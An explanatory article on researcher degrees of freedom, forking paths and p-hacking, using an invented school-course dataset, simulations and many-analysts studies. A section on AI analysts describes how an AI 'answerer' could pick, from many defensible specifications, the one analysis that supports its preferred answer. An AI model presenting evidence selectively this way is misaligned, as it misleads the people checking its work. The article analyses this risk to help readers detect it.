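# Researcher degrees of freedom: how analytic choices change conclusions, and what follows for AI systems that analyse their own evidence

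## What choices does an analysis leave open, and why do they matter when an AI supplies the answer?

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data that the research question does not settle. To find out whether a drug works or whether a tax cut created jobs, researchers have to decide which cases to count, what to measure and how to compare. Competent people decide differently, and sometimes they reach different conclusions from the same data. Statisticians and social scientists have studied this for decades as a source of false findings. The problem now also arises with AI systems, which write and run their own analyses and offer them in support of their answers.

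### One small dataset

Suppose a school wants to know whether a training course raises test scores. It randomly picks ten of twenty pupils to take the course, and gives all twenty the same test before and after. The numbers here are invented.

| Course: before | after | change | No course: before | after | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 56 | +9 | 48 | 46 | −2 |
| 51 | 53 | +2 | 52 | 57 | +5 |
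| 54 | 62 | +8 | 55 | 56 | +1 |
| 57 | 62 | +5 | 58 | 62 | +4 |
| 60 | 70 | +10 | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| 61 | 62 | +1 | 62 | 69 | +7 |
| 64 | 70 | +6 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 69 | 73 | +4 | 68 | 73 | +5 |
| 73 | 82 | +9 | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| 64 | 60 | −4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The course pupil in the bottom row broke a leg and missed six of the eight sessions.

One analyst keeps all twenty pupils and compares the average change. Course pupils gained 5 points and the others gained 2, so the estimated *effect size*, the amount by which the course shifts scores, is 3 points. To check whether the luck of the draw could have produced this gap, the analyst computes a *p-value* under the *null hypothesis*, which here is that the course makes no difference. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) define a p-value informally as the probability,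 under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is 0.096, so if the course made no difference, a gap of at least 3 points in either direction would still turn up about one time in ten.

By convention a result counts as *statistically significant* when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this one does not. The 95% *confidence interval* runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. It contains every effect size that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 cut-off, including zero. The analyst reports that the school has no good evidence that the course works.

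A colleague leaves out the pupil with the broken leg. The course group's average gain rises to 6 points and the estimated effect to 4, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 7.1. The p-value drops to 0.014, and the colleague reports that the course works.

One analyst can argue that a pupil who attended only two of eight sessions reveals little about the course, and that a broken leg has nothing to do with ability. The other can reply that nobody looked for broken legs in the other group, and that excluding unlucky pupils from only one group makes that group's results look better. The two analysts have also answered different questions. Keeping the pupil estimates the effect of being offered a place, while removing the pupil estimates something closer to the effect of attending. The exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate is its *estimand*, and *What Is Your Estimand?* recommends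 that researchers define it without reference to any statistical model. In medicine, *The estimands framework* breaks it into five parts: the population, the treatments compared, the endpoint, the summary measure, and the handling of events such as a patient abandoning treatment. The question "Does the course raise test scores?" specifies almost none of these, so the two analysts could reach different answers to it.

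People also misread the numbers. A p-value of 0.014 does not mean there is a 1.4% chance that the course is useless, because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that it is useless. A small p-value does not mean a large effect either, since a big enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such errors in every group, including researchers and people who teach statistics.

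### The decision points

A *decision point* is a place in an analysis where there are two or more defensible options. A *specification* is one complete set of choices, from raw data to reported estimate. The broken leg is one decision point, and the school's data contain at least six more. Each row in the table below differs from the first analyst's approach only in the choice named, unless the row notes otherwise.

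| Decision point | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Keep or drop the pupil with the broken leg | p = 0.096 or 0.014 |
| Outcome measure | Change in score, or final score | p = 0.096 or 0.45 |
| Control variables | Final score as it stands, or adjusted for the score before | p = 0.45 or 0.11 |
| Model | Compare averages, or compare ranks | p = 0.096 or about 0.08 |
| Standard errors | Treat pupils as independent, or allow for shared classes | Depends on who taught whom |
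| Threshold | Count gaps in both directions, or only gains | p = 0.096 or 0.048 |
| Verdict rule (pupil dropped) | "Works" if significant, or only if the estimate reaches 5 points | Yes or no |

Some of these choices barely affect the result here, but others change the conclusion. Strong pupils stay strong, so final scores vary too much between pupils for a 3-point effect to show clearly. Analysing the change in scores, or adjusting for earlier scores, removes most of that variation. For the choice in the threshold row, an analyst who thinks that a course could hardly lower scores may run a one-sided test, which counts only gains as evidence against the null hypothesis. That halves the p-value to 0.048, which makes the result significant with all twenty pupils still in the data. But if the same analyst adjusts final scores for earlier ones instead of taking the change, which is a textbook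 alternative, the one-sided p-value is 0.053 and the result is no longer significant.

A *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, and it depends on what counts as a separate piece of evidence. If all the course pupils sat in one room with one gifted teacher, their ten scores provide less evidence than ten independent scores would. Some ways of counting are indefensible. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes a hypothetical experiment on ten rats. Counting repeated measurements as if they came from separate animals gives p = 0.045, while the correct count gives p = 0.07 for the same test statistic. The first count is a mistake rather than a defensible choice, and the distinction matters because a reviewer can catch a mistake.

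The verdict rule gets the least attention of the seven choices. With the injured pupil removed, the estimate is 4 points and significant. A head teacher who had decided that the course must deliver 5 points to justify its price would still call it a failure. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) suggests that AI systems may move researchers' freedom to this last step, where estimates are turned into a verdict, though it says its evidence on this point is narrow.

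The school has data from twenty pupils and one test. With two options at each of the first five decision points, it can analyse the data using up to 32 specifications (a few of them coincide). Two thresholds and two verdict rules bring the total to as many as 128 routes from the data to a yes or a no.

In *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) listed 34 kinds of freedom in a psychology experiment, 15 of them in the analysis alone. They point out that an experiment with three conditions allows seven ways of setting up the comparison if the researcher may drop a condition or merge two. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) examined how researchers treated implausibly quick reaction times in roughly 30 articles from one journal. They found cut-offs at 100, 150, 200 and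 300 milliseconds, at the fastest 2.5% of responses, and at two standard deviations below the mean. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

### How the idea developed

Economists worried about this problem long before it had its present name. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, described colleagues who fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and published the one they liked. He demonstrated the problem with 1950 murder rates from 44 American states. A regression (a model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed) with every available variable implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then showed how the estimate could change when researchers with different convictions treated different variables as optional. Someone who believed in punishment and doubted the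 other factors could get estimates from about 23 murders prevented per execution to about 1, while someone who blamed poverty could get estimates from 26 prevented to 12 caused. Leamer called an inference fragile when minor changes in assumptions can reverse it, and asked researchers to report how their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

Economists followed this advice only in part. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* says such sensitivity checks did some good, but credits most of the later progress to better research design, above all real and natural experiments. The school's lottery removes much of the worry about control variables that undermined the murder regressions, but it leaves the other decision points in the table open.

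The phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from Simmons and colleagues, whose 2011 simulations showed how much this freedom raises the rate of *false positives*, findings of an effect where none exists. They blamed ambiguity about the right choice, combined with a researcher's wish for a significant result, rather than dishonesty.

### Honest variation, forking paths and p-hacking

Discussions of analytic freedom often run together three situations that the school's data can keep apart.

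Analysts can reach different results without misbehaving or looking at the data first. Before seeing any scores, two analysts write down their plans. One will keep every pupil, and the other will drop anyone who misses more than half the sessions. They get p-values of 0.096 and 0.014. If the other assumptions behind each test hold, each analyst runs the advertised 5% risk of a false positive. They disagree because they made different reasonable choices, so more honesty would not resolve the disagreement.

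*Forking paths* arise when the data influence the choice of analysis. An analyst notices in the scores that a course pupil fell by 4 points, learns about the broken leg and removes the pupil. The analyst then runs a single test and reports it truthfully. If the pupil had gained 12 points, though, the analyst might well have kept the score as a sign of what even two sessions can do. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014) that one test chosen in this way can mislead as much as a deliberate search. This is because calculating a p-value assumes far more than the null hypothesis, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016). It also assumes that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. When that assumption fails, a p-value of 0.014 can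 be small for reasons unrelated to the course.

*P-hacking* is trying several analyses and reporting one because it is significant. For example, an analyst might work down the table of decision points until a p-value falls below 0.05, then report only that analysis. Some p-hackers cheat deliberately, but Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) caution in *Big little lies* that the practice need not be intentional, because a researcher who wants a result can find sincere reasons for whichever choice produced it. P-hacking differs from forking paths because the analyst runs many tests instead of one, whatever the motive.

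A reader may not be able to tell the three histories apart, because all three can lead to the same published sentence, "The course raised scores by 4 points, p = 0.014." The data and code may also be identical.

### When an AI supplies the answer

An *AI analyst* is a language-model agent that writes and runs its own analysis code and reports a result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, note that such agents face the same decisions as people about which variables to use, whose data to keep, which model to fit and what to emphasise in the write-up. In their experiments, each agent fitted 100 candidate specifications and then picked one to report, in roughly 15 minutes and for about $1.68. Trying a hundred specifications used to be tedious enough that researchers did less of it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) concludes that evidence therefore becomes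 abundant and open to selective reporting.

An *answerer* is an AI system that answers a question and supplies an analysis or experiment as support for people to check. This is appealing when people cannot judge the answer directly, because they can at least inspect the support. If people ask an answerer whether the school's course works, it can reply "yes" and attach the analysis that drops the injured pupil, or reply "no" and attach the one that keeps every pupil. In both cases the code runs, the arithmetic is right and the stated reason for dropping or keeping the pupil makes sense.

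Rerunning the code is worth doing because it exposes invented numbers and other results that the code does not produce. But rerunning the "yes" analysis will give 0.014 every time, and rerunning the "no" analysis will give 0.096, so a rerun confirms only that the answerer computed its number correctly from the choices it made. Testing *robustness* means changing those choices within the defensible range and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

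Published results that can be reproduced with the original analysis can still change substantially under other valid choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents examine ten empirical studies from a leading management journal. The agents first reproduced the original estimates for all ten. They then listed alternative choices for each study, discarded those that a separate agent rated invalid, and ran the rest, for a total of 1,755 estimates. In one study, the effect kept its published direction in every valid specification but was statistically significant in only 30% of them. In two other studies, no valid specification reproduced both the direction and the significance.

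Those figures depend on an AI agent's judgement about what counted as valid and how to compute uncertainty. In three of the ten studies, the agent rejected the original authors' headline choice, and a reader who sides with the authors there would get figures more favourable to the studies. Still, Gao and Xiao found that the published texts mostly did not mention the choices most able to overturn their conclusions, so a reader who only reran the code would not have known which choices to dispute.

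How much freedom an answerer gains by choosing the analysis as well as the answer depends on how far the defensible specifications agree. If nearly all of them agree, an answerer biased towards the other conclusion can find few analyses to support it, so a supporting analysis is good evidence. If they split, it can find support for either conclusion. For the school, combining the exclusion choice with the choice between change and final score gives four specifications, with two-sided p-values of 0.096, 0.014, 0.45 and 0.39. Only the specification with p = 0.014 supports "yes", but an answerer biased towards "yes" could use it to justify that answer.

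## How can flexible analysis turn noise into a finding?

Suppose the school's course does nothing. One test at the usual threshold, α = 0.05, will still come out significant 5% of the time. If an analyst runs K independent tests, the chance that none of them is significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself K times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)^K

When there are no real effects and each independent test uses a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 99.4% for 100, so an analyst who can try 100 tests is almost certain to find something to report.

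Analyses of a single dataset are not independent, though, because they use mostly the same data. So researchers have had to simulate ordinary flexibility to learn its effects.

### Four small freedoms

Simmons and colleagues generated random data containing no effect, using a basic design with two groups of 20 people. For each kind of freedom a researcher might have in analysing the data, they simulated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one permitted analysis was significant at the 0.05 level.

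| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test either of two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
| Test at 20 people per group and, if the result is not significant, add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Ignore gender, control for it, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, then compare any two or look for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
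| Choose outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Choose outcome, sample size and use of gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of these freedoms looks alarming alone, but a researcher who used all four to study an effect that does not exist would get a false positive 60.7% of the time. Combining every option gives at least 72 analyses per study. If those analyses were independent, the false-positive rate would be 97.5%. The rate is lower because the analyses overlap, but it is still about what 18 independent tests would produce.

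A stricter threshold greatly reduces false positives, but they remain far more common than the nominal rate implies. At the 0.01 level, the rate with all four freedoms falls to 21.5%, which is more than 21 times the nominal rate, compared with 12 times at the 0.05 level. Repeated checking also produces many false positives. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again each time one person is added to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group gets a false positive 22% of the time.

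Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) says the article shook psychology because it suggested that most published results could be false positives. The simulation cannot establish that, because the 60.7% applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms in every study and studies only effects that do not exist. The share of false findings in a real literature also depends on how many of the tested effects are real and how hard researchers search for significant results.

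Simmons and colleagues then produced an absurd finding with real participants. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the Beatles listeners were younger, at 20.1 years against 21.5 (p = 0.040). Everything in this account was true, and the statistical method was standard.

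That account left out that there were 34 students and that some of them had heard a third song. The researchers had also asked ten other questions, including mother's age, political orientation and how much the students would enjoy eating at a diner, and could have used any of the answers as a control variable or an outcome. They had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. By chance, the students in the Beatles group were slightly younger, and adjusting for father's age made that difference statistically significant. Without the adjustment, the gap shrank to 0.9 years and p rose to 0.33.

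### How a single test can mislead

The researchers in the song study knew they were searching, but forking paths inflate error even without a search. To show why, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguished four procedures in *The garden of forking paths*. Here y is the data, T is the test statistic and φ stands for the analytic choices.

- A fixed test, T(y). There is only one test, whatever the data look like.
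- A preregistered test, T(y; φ). Several tests are possible, but the researcher commits to one before seeing the data.
- A data-chosen test, T(y; φ(y)). The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
- Fishing, T(y; φ_j) for j = 1 to J. The researcher runs J tests and reports the best.

Their argument starts from the fact that a p-value depends on data that did not occur, so calculating it correctly requires knowing how the researcher would have analysed those other datasets. A researcher who fixed the test in advance, for example by preregistering it, would have run the same test on any of them, so the 5% false-positive rate holds. If the data influenced the choice of test, other data would have led to other tests, each with its own chance of a significant result, but the published p-value accounts only for the test the researcher ran.

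A larger version of the school experiment might have equal numbers of boys and girls and a course that has no effect. The analyst sees from the averages that the gap is bigger among girls, thinks of a sensible reason why girls might benefit more, and tests only the girls. Had the gap been bigger among boys, the analyst would have thought of a reason for that. The analyst runs only one test, but always on the group with the bigger gap, so the result is significant whenever either group's would have been. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the analyst had tested both groups and hidden the weaker result. If the analyst had chosen girls before seeing any scores, the rate would have been 5%.

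Stefan and Schönbrodt similarly argue that in deliberate p-hacking, the false-positive rate depends on how many tests a researcher would have been willing to run. Someone who finds significance on the first test, but would have run up to nine more, has the same inflated rate as someone who needed all ten.

### Red shirts

One of the published studies Gelman and Loken examined was by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported in 2013 that women on their most fertile days were three times as likely to be wearing a red or pink shirt as women at other times in the menstrual cycle. Their evidence came from 100 people online and 24 students.

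Gelman and Loken listed points where different data could have led Beall and Tracy to a different analysis. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Another team, publishing on a similar theme in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, but a difference in only one of the colours would also have suited their theory. They found the pattern in both samples, but they could have attributed a pattern in only one to the difference in age. Their exclusions were also inconsistent, since 9 of the 24 students stayed in the analysis despite not meeting the stated rule about distance from the start of menstruation. Gelman and Loken accepted that Beall and Tracy had not tried many analyses in search of a significant result.

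Tracy and Beall had already answered an earlier version of this criticism, and Gelman published their reply in *Response by Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall to my critique*. They wrote that they had taken the fertility window from earlier research before running any analysis, and had used no other. They said they had combined red and pink because pink is light red and their theory concerned shades of red. They had also reported the results without the debatable exclusions in endnotes. Significant differences in other colours, they argued, would have counted against them. They also asked how much freedom it would take to make a false positive likely, given that if there is no effect, two independent studies will both be significant with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

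If researchers can choose the analysis separately for each study, five independent paths in each are enough to raise the chance of a false positive to 23% per study and about 5% for both together, which is 20 times the figure Tracy and Beall gave. If the second sample had to repeat the first sample's analysis exactly, the chance of two false positives is 0.23 × 0.05, or about 1%. The two samples did share a main comparison, which favours Tracy and Beall. But Gelman noted that they could have reported an effect in one sample only, or pooled the two, and each option adds routes to a publishable result. The calculation depends on how many of these routes Tracy and Beall would have taken, which nobody can observe.

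Gelman reported that Tracy and Beall ran a new study and found no effect. They then proposed that the effect depends on the weather, found preliminary support for this in their old data, and confirmed the predicted pattern in a further study of 209 women. They still found an overall effect when they pooled all 779 participants, though in one version, with a window of days 7 to 14, the odds ratio was 1.76 (p = 0.046), compared with 3.85 and 8.67 in the original samples. Gelman observed that when they got different data, they did different analyses. Revising a theory after a failed replication is ordinary science, and they disclosed the revision. But it shows that their later analysis depended on the data, which makes it more plausible that the analysis in their first paper did too, but doesn't prove it.

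A clearer example comes from the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl. According to American Scientist, they found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a large new sample and an analysis fixed in advance. The new result was not significant (p = 0.59), even though the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance if the first estimate was right.

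Researchers who receive this criticism still tend to hear it as an accusation of fishing. In *Beyond Statistical Myopia* (2026), psychologists who had studied perceived time and physical healing complained that their critics had misdescribed their methods. The critics answered in *Reply to Aungle et al* that analytic steps usually depend on the data when they aren't preregistered. They said they had never meant to suggest that anyone tested many factors and reported only the significant ones.

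### When does a fork need a correction?

Most analysts check for outliers or skewed scores before choosing a test. If every such check invalidated the p-value, few published p-values would be valid. Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, therefore distinguished "result-biased" rules, under which a researcher keeps testing until something is significant, from "result-neutral" rules such as "take logarithms if the scores are badly skewed".

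Rubin concluded that even neutral rules need a correction. Three yes-or-no choices create eight potential tests, which by Rubin's calculation raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 33.66%. Researchers can correct for these tests because they can count them. Rubin suggests dividing the significance threshold by two for one choice and by four for two. In Rubin's view, writing the rule down beforehand does not help, because the rule would still lead to different tests in different samples. Researchers cannot correct for p-hacking this way, because nobody knows how many tests they would have tried.

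The 33.66% figure is wrong. It equals 1 − 0.95^8, the false-positive rate for a researcher who runs eight independent tests and counts a success on any of them. A researcher following a neutral rule runs only one of the eight, so the overall false-positive rate is the average of the rates along the eight paths, weighted by how often the data lead down each. If the rate on every path is 5%, the average is also 5%, however many paths there are.

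Whether each path keeps its 5% false-positive rate depends on what the analyst looks at when choosing. Suppose the school's analyst sees all twenty scores but not who took the course, and decides from those scores alone to take logarithms. If the course changed nobody's score, the lottery alone determined which scores belong to which group, so the unlabelled scores give no information about which group did better. The analyst can then compare the observed gap with the gaps produced by reshuffling the labels, a method called a permutation test. Its false-positive rate is at most 5% for any set of scores, whichever transformation those scores led the analyst to choose. The analyst doesn't need to correct for having had a choice, and halving the threshold would only make real effects harder to detect.

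Other rules on Rubin's list do inflate the false positive rate. One is to test whether the effect differs between groups only if the overall effect is not significant. A researcher who would accept either finding as support for the theory gets a second chance at a significant result, and if the two tests are independent, the rate is again 9.75%. So counting forks gives the wrong answer in both cases. A correction is needed when the choice of test is related to the result it will give, as with the analyst who tested whichever sex had the bigger gap.

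Rubin (2024) later took a very different position in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*. The paper applies the formula 1 − (1 − α)^k but counts only the tests that the reported claim formally relies on. Suppose a researcher tests for a difference between men's and women's liking for ice cream in several European countries and reports only France. Rubin accepts that this may bias a claim about Europe, but argues that the claim about France rests on one test, so its Type I error (false positive) rate is still 5%, whether or not the researcher mentions the other countries.

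If there are 20 countries and no difference in any of them, the French test is indeed wrong 5% of the time, but the researcher has a 64% chance of finding a significant difference in at least one country. Rubin's rate applies if someone always tests France. A reader who hears about France only because its result was significant needs the broader rate, which covers all 20 tests. Rubin does not defend concealment and agrees that these practices can lead to wrong theoretical conclusions, but prefers not to call them inflated error rates, so part of the dispute is about words. The broader rate is the useful one for the school, because the head teacher asked whether the course works, not whether it shows an effect under one particular combination of outcome, exclusions and test.

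### Why 100 specifications are not 100 chances

Each agent that Miao and colleagues studied fitted 100 specifications before choosing one to report. If these were independent tests, a false positive would be practically certain, but they were not independent because they all used the same dataset. A simple model shows how much this changes the probability.

A *z-score* is an estimate divided by its standard error. If there is no effect, it behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a one-sided 2.5% test counts it as significant above 1.96. Let the z-score from specification k be

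z_k = √ρ·c + √(1−ρ)·e_k

where c and all the e_k are independent draws from that same distribution. The term c is luck shared by every specification, for instance because the pupils who won places on the course happened to be improving anyway. The term e_k is luck peculiar to one specification, such as whether its outlier rule happens to remove an awkward case. Any two z-scores then have a correlation of ρ. The analyst reports the largest.

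For a given value of c, the specifications are independent, so the chance that all K fall short of 1.96 is the chance that one does, raised to the power K. Averaging over c gives

P(false positive) = 1 − E[ Φ( (1.96 − √ρ·c) / √(1−ρ) )^K ]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and E is the average over c. Numerical integration with ρ = 0.8 gives these rates:

| Specifications tried | Independent | Correlated at 0.8 |
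|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 92.0% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 28.7% |

Searching 100 correlated specifications produces a false positive about as often as running eight independent tests, because the analyst can choose among the e_k but c is the same in every specification. The largest of 100 draws averages about 2.5, which is enough to exceed 1.96 when the tests are independent. When ρ = 0.8, each e_k is multiplied by √0.2, or 0.45, so the largest adds only about 1.1 to the z-score. The shared component must supply the remaining 0.84, which requires c to be above roughly 0.94. That happens in about 17% of samples, or 18% in the exact calculation, which allows for variation in the largest draw. Trying ten times as many specifications raises the average largest draw only from 2.5 to 3.2, so the extra searching adds little.

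Still, 18% is about seven times the nominal 2.5%, and an analyst who would accept an effect in either direction gets a false positive about 36% of the time. The model also assumes that the specifications centre on the truth, which favours the analyst. If all 100 leave out the same important factor, they can agree closely and all be wrong. The 0.8 is an assumed value. The real value varies from dataset to dataset, and researchers can estimate the real spread by running every defensible specification they can list.

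Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated 12 p-hacking strategies on data with no effect. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes raised the false-positive rate to roughly 40%, as the formula for independent tests predicts. Switching between seven tests of the same two-group comparison, such as the t-test and its rank-based alternative, raised it to only about 7.5%, compared with 30% for seven independent tests. Trying 12 methods of detecting outliers raised it to almost 30%.

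A strategy also adds less to the false-positive rate when a researcher has already tried others. Excluding outliers at a moderate level raised the rate by 10 percentage points, from 5% to 15%, when it was the only strategy used. It added 3.5 points after the simulated researcher had tried different ways of filling in missing data, transforming variables and trimming a questionnaire.

Larger samples gave little or no protection under most of the strategies, because when there is no effect, a z-score varies as much in a large sample as in a small one. Larger samples do make the false effect smaller, so a reader who checks the effect's size as well as its p-value may notice that it is trivial.

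An analyst looking for a significant result therefore gains most from choices that change which numbers go into the test. In the school's data, comparing ranks instead of averages barely changed the p-value, but dropping one pupil changed whether the result was significant.

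## What happened when independent teams analysed the same data?

In a *many-analysts study*, organisers give independent teams the same data and the same question, then compare their answers. Two ordinary studies may disagree because they drew different samples, but here every team starts from the same sample, so any disagreement comes from the analysts' choices and mistakes. This measures how much competent researchers differ in practice when none of them needs a particular answer, whereas simulations show how far flexible analysis can change a result.

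### How a many-analysts study works

The organisers of these studies pick a dataset and a hypothesis, then advertise for volunteers. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, advertised through academic associations and social media for teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Of the 106 teams that expressed interest, 88 completed the first questionnaire and 73 finished. In a brain-imaging study, a similar share dropped out, leaving 70 of the 97 registered teams. The results therefore describe volunteers who finished, and other researchers might agree with one another more or less than these teams did.

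Organisers also try to remove any reason to prefer one result. Breznau and colleagues promised coauthorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found. The brain-imaging teams agreed in writing not to discuss their results with anyone until the study was over. These arrangements take away most of the motive for p-hacking, but a team that looks at the data before settling on an analysis can still let what it sees influence its choice. To limit this, Breznau and colleagues asked each team to submit a plan before running its models.

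The teams send back their estimates, a verdict and usually their code. When the organisers of the immigration study reran the code, they found coding mistakes and models that did not match the teams' descriptions, and some teams' results changed once they learned of these problems. Many studies add peer review, in which other researchers rate each team's methods without seeing its results. Some also let teams revise. In the immigration study, teams could change their models even after seeing everyone else's results, but none did.

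### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) made the method famous with *Many analysts, one data set*. They gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same data and asked them whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated *odds ratios* ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that skin tone made no difference. At 2.93, a dark-skinned player's odds of a red card are almost three times those of a light-skinned player, and at 0.89 they are slightly lower.

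Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. No two teams used the same specification. Normally, one team would have analysed the data and published one paper. If that team had been picked at random from these 29, there would have been a 31% chance that its paper reported no significant evidence of bias.

At least two other participants reviewed each analysis without knowing its result. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in RealKM's *2018's top 100 journal articles* (2019), the ratings of quality did not account for the variation in results. An editor who chose only the highly rated analyses would probably still have accepted conflicting papers. Sociologists who later reanalysed the study attributed much of the conflict to an unclear question, which they thought teams had read in four different ways.

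### Similar maps, opposite verdicts

Analysing brain scans involves many more choices than analysing a table of football statistics. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams scans of 108 people who had accepted or refused gambles while in a scanner. Each gamble offered an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. The teams tested nine hypotheses, fixed in advance, each stating that activity in a named brain region would track the size of the possible gain or loss. They had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to each one, using their laboratory's usual methods. All but one had published this kind of research before.

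| Hypotheses | Teams answering yes |
|---|---|
| One | 59 of 70 (84.3%) |
| Three | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| Five | 15 to 26 of 70 (21.4% to 37.1%) |

On average across the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. The maximum possible is 50%, which would mean that teams split evenly on every hypothesis. For each hypothesis, at least four teams answered yes using a workflow they considered normal, so someone who wanted a yes could have obtained one for any of the nine.

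The study is especially informative because the teams handed in their intermediate work. A team first cleans the images, corrects for head movement and aligns the brains with one another. It then estimates how closely activity follows the possible gain or loss in each of more than 100,000 small cubes of brain, called voxels, which produces a statistical map with a score for every voxel. The team keeps only the voxels that pass a threshold strict enough to account for so many tests. Finally, someone judges whether those voxels lie in the region named in the hypothesis.

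Before thresholding, the maps from many teams were similar. For each hypothesis, maps within a large cluster of teams correlated with one another at between 0.44 and 0.85 on average. These teams still gave different answers; in the main cluster for the first hypothesis, 38% said yes and the rest said no. After thresholding, the maps had little in common. Some teams had no active voxels and others had tens of thousands. Of the voxels that at least one of two teams counted as active, typically between 0% and 6% were counted as active by both.

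In the last two steps, teams chose their own thresholds and drew the boundaries of brain regions differently. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested whether these choices explained the varying answers by applying a single threshold and a single definition of each region to every team's map. The answers still varied about as much as before. The differences between the maps were therefore large enough to change answers near the cut-off, even where the maps as a whole were similar.

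Some of those differences came from identifiable choices. Teams with smoother maps, in which neighbouring voxels had more similar scores, were more likely to say yes. The smoothing that teams applied deliberately did not predict their answers, so the smoothness that mattered probably came from other steps, such as how they modelled head movement. The software package and the method of correcting for multiple tests also seemed to matter, but a second analysis did not consistently support those two findings.

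Other differences were mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were opposite to those in the main cluster. Four of them used a model that did not properly separate the response to the size of the gain from the response to the task itself. Two more included extra variables that changed the meaning of the main one. A reviewer who knew what to look for could have caught these errors, but correcting them would not have resolved the disagreements among teams in the main cluster.

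The organisers combined all the teams' maps, adjusting for the maps coming from the same scans, and found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. They concluded that this kind of imaging can give reliable answers, but that one workflow's result is a poor predictor of what others would find.

Researchers in the field overestimated how often teams would report a significant result. The organisers ran two prediction markets, in which people traded on the share of teams that would do so for each hypothesis. Traders who had analysed the data themselves expected an average of 60%, and outsiders expected 69%. The actual average was below a third. The traders who had analysed the data still ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, so they knew which results were stronger.

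### How far do the recorded choices explain the spread?

If analytic choices cause the disagreement, a sufficiently detailed record of those choices should explain it. Breznau and colleagues tested this. Their teams used survey data from 31 countries, collected in up to five separate years between 1985 and 2016, in which people answered six questions about what governments should provide. The organisers supplied two measures of immigration, the immigrant share of the population and the yearly change in that share. Most teams therefore ran at least 12 models, one for each pairing of question and measure, and one team ran 124.

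The 71 teams with numerical results produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The rest did not differ significantly from zero. The 73 teams reached 89 conclusions, because 16 teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these conclusions, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that these data could not test it.

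Teams also drew different conclusions from similar results. The share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. The organisers had not said what would count as support, so teams had to choose their own verdict rule, as in the school example. Many teams that "rejected" the hypothesis had found nothing conclusive.

The organisers then recorded 166 decisions across all the models, such as which countries to include, how to measure the outcome and which estimator to use. They tried to predict the results from the 107 decisions that were each made by at least three teams. Features of the research design explained 2.6% of the total variance in the estimates. Characteristics of the researchers explained at most another 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. These factors explained somewhat more of the variance between teams'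 average results, but 82.4% of it remained unexplained.

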